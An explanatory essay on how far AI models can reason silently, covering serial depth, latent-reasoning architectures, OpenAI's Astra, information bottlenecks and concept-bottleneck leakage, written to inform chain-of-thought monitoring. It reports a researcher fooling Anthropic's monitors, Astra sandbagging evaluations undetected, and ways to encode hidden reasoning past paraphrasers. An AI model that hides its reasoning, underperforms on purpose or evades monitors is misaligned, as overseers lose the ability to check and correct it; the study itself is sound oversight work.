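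Before Astra, the evidence on the most capable models was more reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained information about the architectures of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, states that none of these models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. METR also tested them on four benchmarks without written reasoning and concluded that they relied on written reasoning for hard tasks.

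One of METR's experiments is relevant to NEED. A researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. At least for this person, the plan took a lot of writing. A model that can do more of the work silently would leave fewer notes.

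### Designs that remove the limit

The limit holds only if a model has to write words to carry out long reasoning. Coconut, a design Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this requirement. It feeds the vector at the top of the network straight back in at the bottom, without picking a token. A model can repeat this many times before it writes anything.

The opaque depth is then the depth of one forward pass multiplied by the number of silent repetitions. At 1,000 repetitions, the opaque depth of a network as deep as Gemma 3 27B would rise from 11,662 steps to about 11.7 million. The vector can also carry thousands of times as many bits as a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume in their calculation that such vectors are unreadable, but they note that people might be able to translate them into words, in which case the vectors could count as readable.

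Wang and colleagues proposed full-bandwidth transformers in 2026. These models keep the text and add a second channel that passes vectors from one token to the next. The written reasoning might look normal while much of the actual reasoning passes through this channel, which would be a side wire of the kind described in the first section.

A narrow channel can still be unreadable. In "abstract chain of thought", another design from 2026, a model reasons in newly invented tokens that have no connection to human language. Each token carries no more bits than a word from a vocabulary of the same size, but nobody can look up what it means. Sheffield and colleagues considered a rule that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as readable, but rejected it partly because it would count these tokens as readable along with ordinary words.

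Opaque memory would weaken the limit further. If a model could store activations after one conversation and continue from them in the next, the hidden chain could grow for as long as the model stayed in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers, the width and the length of the text would then no longer limit the chain's length.

A limit on the size of the workspace, if there is one, might remain despite these changes. In Huginn, which runs the same layers repeatedly, workspace occupancy stayed level across the repetitions. Such a model might be able to run more steps of computation without holding more in its workspace at once.

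### The dispute over Astra

The week Astra was released, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), safety experts worried that part of the model's reasoning would no longer appear in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible.

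Looping alone does not remove the limit on steps. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, adds that a looped model may need fewer written steps because it does more computation between tokens, but so would a larger ordinary model. The number of loops matters because running the same layers fifty times is much easier than building a network with fifty times as many layers.

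Depth also depends on what later tokens can read. If the passes share one key-value cache, the first pass at a new token may be able to read a result from the last pass at the previous token. Information could then return to the first pass without being written out as a word, and depth would grow with every token. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate this variant as far deeper than ordinary looping.

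*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would exclude a design with thousands of silent repetitions but still allow a considerable increase over Astra's immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think those predecessors may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep. At the growth rate they project for ordinary transformers, an increase of that size would take about three to six years.

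Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth plausibly contributed but say the actual cause is unclear. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture. Depth only sets an upper limit on silent reasoning, and better training can bring a model closer to that limit without adding layers.

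## Bottlenecks built in by design

The limits on serial depth come from a network's design, so they hold however the network is trained. A developer could try to limit bits the same way, by building a network whose parts can exchange only a fixed amount of information. SIZE and NO OTHER STORE would then be properties of the design instead of guesses about what training has produced.

### What an enforceable limit requires

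Suppose one part of a network, the receiver, produces the answer. Let M be everything it already has, including the question, let A be what another part knows, and let Y be the answer. If at most n messages reach the receiver, and each is one of k possible symbols, then

I(A;Y|M) ≤ n log₂ k

For a given M, the answer can depend on A only through the messages, and n messages from an alphabet of k symbols can form at most kⁿ sequences. Four messages from an alphabet of 256 symbols therefore carry at most 32 bits, whatever encoding the network uses.

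The formula is valid only if the designer has found every route to the receiver. Information can also travel through a shared encoder, a skip connection, a state that persists from one token to the next, or the text written so far. Each route must carry a finite number of bits per use, and the designer has to count the uses. Discrete symbols keep the number of bits finite, and so does random noise if the signal's strength is bounded. The variational bottleneck adds noise but only penalises information on average, so it does not limit the information carried for a single input.

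### A model with one channel between its parts

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) describes a language model in which every route can be listed. The model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), has 6.9 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It answers questions about small worlds of four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only records of who holds what, another reads only records of who is where, and two more have no records. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the first module's record of who holds it with the second's record of where that person is.

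AFGW computes each token in four rounds. In every round, the readers query their own records, and each module updates its private state and writes a packet of 640 numbers. Learned weights determine how much each packet contributes to a single broadcast, which every module receives in the next round. The type of question determines which reader is the receiver. The output layer takes as input the state of that reader and what that reader has just read, but not the workspace. The model learned everything else, including what to send, from final answers alone.

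He and Wu proved that with the channel off, so that every broadcast is zero, the answer depends only on the question and the receiver's own records. The network encodes each record separately, so the receiver's records contain no information from the other reader's. The receiver starts each token with an empty private state, so its first query can depend only on the question and the answer so far. That query retrieves only the receiver's own records, so its next state depends only on those records, the question and the answer so far. The same reasoning applies to the remaining rounds. Because the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the answer so far is itself determined by the question and the receiver's records.

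With the channel off, the receiver must give the same answer in any two worlds that differ only in the other reader's records. Even an ideal predictor limited to the receiver's records would correctly answer only 46 to 53 per cent of composition questions, which need both readers. With the channel on, four trained models answered 98 per cent of them correctly. Switching it off lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, to well below that of the ideal predictor. On questions that one reader can answer alone, accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points.

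The theorem applies only when the channel's capacity is zero. When the channel is on, each broadcast consists of 640 32-bit numbers, or 20,480 bits, although naming one of four people takes only 2 bits. So AFGW meets the condition on routes but sets no useful limit on bits. If a designer rounded every broadcast to one of 256 codes, the three broadcasts that the receiver reads would carry at most 24 bits per token. Nobody has reported how well AFGW would work under such a limit.

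### Using a message or passing it on

A fall in accuracy when the channel is off shows that something necessary passes through it, but doesn't show what that is. The holder-reader might send "Jeff", which the receiver then looks up in its own records. If the holder-reader also had access to the places, it might work out "room" itself and send that, and the receiver would only pass it on. In either case, the model would answer correctly with the channel on and fail with it off.

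He and Wu separated the two cases by transplanting a packet from one world into another. In the original world, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor world, Bill has it in the kitchen. The researchers replaced the holder-reader's packet with the one it had written in the donor world:

| What the receiver does with the packet | Predicted answer | Share of answers |
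|---|---|---|
| ignores it | room | 0.7% |
| passes on the donor's answer | kitchen | 1.0% |
| looks up the new holder in its own records | hospital | 97.2% |

Without the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer, "hospital" in this example, in only 0.4 per cent of cases. The choice of donor world is essential because, if Bill had been in the hospital in both worlds, passing on the answer and looking it up would both have produced "hospital". He and Wu also checked the test on small networks built to work in only one of the two ways, and it classified all 4,096 cases correctly.

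Restoring the receiver's original queries in the last round, while leaving the transplant in place, brought back the original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The packet therefore works by changing which record the receiver looks up.

A narrow channel between modules restricts covert planning only when the plan has to combine knowledge from several of them. If a single module knew about the servers, the staff and the logs, it could work out a 1,000-bit strategy internally and send one short command at a time. A designer would therefore have to limit what each module knows and can compute, as well as what passes between them.

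Training can also change which module does the final lookup. He and Wu trained models in which the sending module could read both sets of records, and these models still left the final lookup to the receiver. But when the researchers scrambled the receiver's records in a quarter of the composition examples, the sender in all four models trained this way passed on finished answers in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. The inequality would hold for both kinds of model, so a proven limit on the channel does not show which module does the planning.

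### Models that go around the workspace

He and Wu also built a model with the same kinds of parts, but they let one module read all the records and let the output layer read the workspace directly. Two models of this design answered every test question correctly. Setting the broadcast to zero for all modules changed none of 2,048 answers, because the module that read the records did both lookups in its own private state. The workspace served mainly to pass information to the output layer, and when the researchers emptied it for that layer, 405 answers became wrong. A tight limit on the broadcast between modules would have restricted these models very little.

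Another experiment added a second connection between the two readers and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. Zeroing the workspace in the two finished models then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. A transplanted packet still changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size, so the models used both routes but could manage with either. The theorem no longer applies to them, because the receiver can learn about the other reader's records while the workspace is off.

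When the second connection started at zero and the workspace always stayed on, training left the connection practically unused. A guarantee still has to include the connection in its calculation, because further training could bring it into use.

Ordinary transformers have many such routes. In an experiment by He and Wu, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, had to name the owner of an object and then look up that person's locker code. Transplanting the representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. But erasing the name's entries in the key-value cache only lowered the number of correct answers from 100 to 69, so the model could evidently identify the owner from elsewhere in the text.

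### What limited slots do to performance

A bottleneck does not always make a network worse. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces direct connections between modules with a workspace of a few slots, each holding a vector. Modules compete through attention to write to the slots, and then all modules read the slots. The designer can let every module contribute a little or let only the few with the highest attention scores write.

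In one experiment, a network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls. The researchers varied the number of slots and measured how well the network kept the balls apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| none (direct connections) | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
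| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

With two slots, the network did worse than with direct connections between modules. Five slots worked best, and with ten most of the benefit was gone. Goyal and colleagues suggest that limited space forces modules to specialise and share only relevant information. The best number presumably depends on the task, which is a problem for a general-purpose model that must handle simple and complicated requests through the same slots.

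The number of slots also doesn't determine how much information a workspace can hold. In one model each slot consisted of 160 numbers, so two slots at 16 bits per number could hold 5,120 bits. The modules also add what they read to private states, where information can stay without entering the workspace. When He and Wu tested a four-slot workspace of this type, transplanting one packet produced hybrid answers in 235 and 213 of 512 cases, while transplanting three did so in 432 and 416. The models had spread the content over several writes, so limiting any single write would have left much of it unrestricted.

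A narrower workspace can help with step-by-step reasoning. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a network that adds two numbers by starting from one of them and repeatedly adding 1. Its workspace has ten dimensions, one for each digit in the simpler version. The network did better than a transformer and an older type of recurrent network on most sums with numbers it had not been trained to add. But only one of the two numbers enters the workspace. The other goes straight to the controller, which has its own memory and sets how many times 1 is added, so measuring the workspace's ten dimensions would miss that second number.

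### Graded values and hidden messages

Concept-bottleneck models are the best-studied attempt to force a network's reasoning through a readable channel. They first estimate a set of named concepts, such as "has fur" or "has claws", and then predict a label from those estimates alone. A person can check the estimates and correct mistakes. But most of these models pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, and those probabilities can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

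Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. The first half of the network can rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog. The second half compares the two numbers and names the animal, although the concepts themselves cannot distinguish them. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

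I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ their graded versions. If "fur" and "tail" leave cat and dog equally likely and the graded values settle the matter, the leakage is 1 bit.

In an extreme case, one of Havasi and colleagues' models got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1 per cent of bird photographs but named the correct species, out of 200, for 82 per cent. Training had rewarded correct labels much more than correct concepts, so the model learned to use the concept values to encode information about the species in a way that did not match the concepts' meanings.

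Leakage can occur even without that reward. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise only whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, on images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using its two outputs. The correct outputs were always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, but the second network was right 69 per cent of the time. How confidently the first network ruled out a 4 depended on the general shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that.

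Training both halves together makes the effect stronger. In another test, the label was whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing only those two signs gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time. The model exceeded 90 per cent because its two concepts also encoded information about the third number. Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding an unnamed output did not reliably remove this information from the named ones.

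Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes any extra information carried by the values in between. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on artificial tasks where the concepts should not help, rounding brings accuracy back to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing. One set of 112 binary concepts carries at most 112 bits, but a network that uses many sets can receive more. One of Havasi and colleagues' models averages its prediction over 200 randomly drawn sets of concept values, so a strict bound would have to count up to 22,400 binary values.

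Discrete values limit how much information a channel carries but don't determine what that information means. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with 100 random yes-or-no questions about the pixels. The answers alone were enough to distinguish odd digits from even ones 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for graded answers. Identifying a bird species takes fewer than 8 bits, so 112 binary concepts leave over 100 bits in which a network could, in principle, encode something else.

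Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the training objective, which requires each value to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. They added noise and a penalty on any information beyond the concept. Leakage can also be low because a model doesn't use its concepts at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design for this reason, since it predicts the label directly from the image.

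### The price of a tight limit

How much a limit costs depends on how much of the task fits through the channel. Almudévar and colleagues trained their model to name the shape of an object from concepts that did not determine it. The middle column shows how far the concept values reduced uncertainty about a further, unnamed property of the image:

| Penalty | Leaked information | Correct shape |
|---|---|---|
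| none | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| weak | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| medium | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| strong | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The model still identified all the named concepts, but it failed because an accurate answer required information they did not contain. On bird photographs, the strong penalty lowered performance by only about four points, but some leakage remained.

With a complete set of concepts, using discrete values may reduce accuracy only slightly. Havasi and colleagues reached 81.7 per cent on the bird species with binary concepts, compared with 82.7 for their best graded model, by letting each concept depend on those already predicted. When they removed some of the concepts, they could restore the lost accuracy by adding up to 100 unnamed binary ones. A developer under commercial pressure would probably also add unnamed concepts to recover accuracy, and 100 unnamed bits are more than three times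 what the ten-step plan in the first section needs.

Nobody can write down a complete set of concepts for a general-purpose language model, so its channel would have to be wide enough for unforeseen tasks. Suppose a developer allows 100 bits per token and the visible task uses 80. The 20 spare bits at one token cannot hold a 30-bit plan, but the 40 spare bits across two tokens can. Over a 1,000-token answer, the spare capacity adds up to 20,000 bits if the network can store what it receives. A per-token limit therefore restricts a long-running agent only if the developer also controls what the agent stores from one token to the next.

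A tighter limit pushes the network to fit more information into each symbol. A proven bound on capacity still holds, because it applies to every code, but the contents may become harder to read. A code close to capacity has little redundancy, and redundancy helps an outsider recognise patterns. The network might then do its ordinary work in symbols that look like noise, and an overseer would know how many bits passed but not whether they concerned a bug or a blackmail attempt.

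Written text is already a discrete channel, and the same difficulty arises there. UK AISI lists bounds on encoded reasoning as an open problem and also asks whether anyone can prove how well existing countermeasures such as paraphrasing work. If a second model rewrites every sentence before the first model reads it again, the rewriting destroys a code based on word choice. But a faithful paraphrase must preserve the content, so the first model could still encode 3 bits by choosing which of eight servers to mention.
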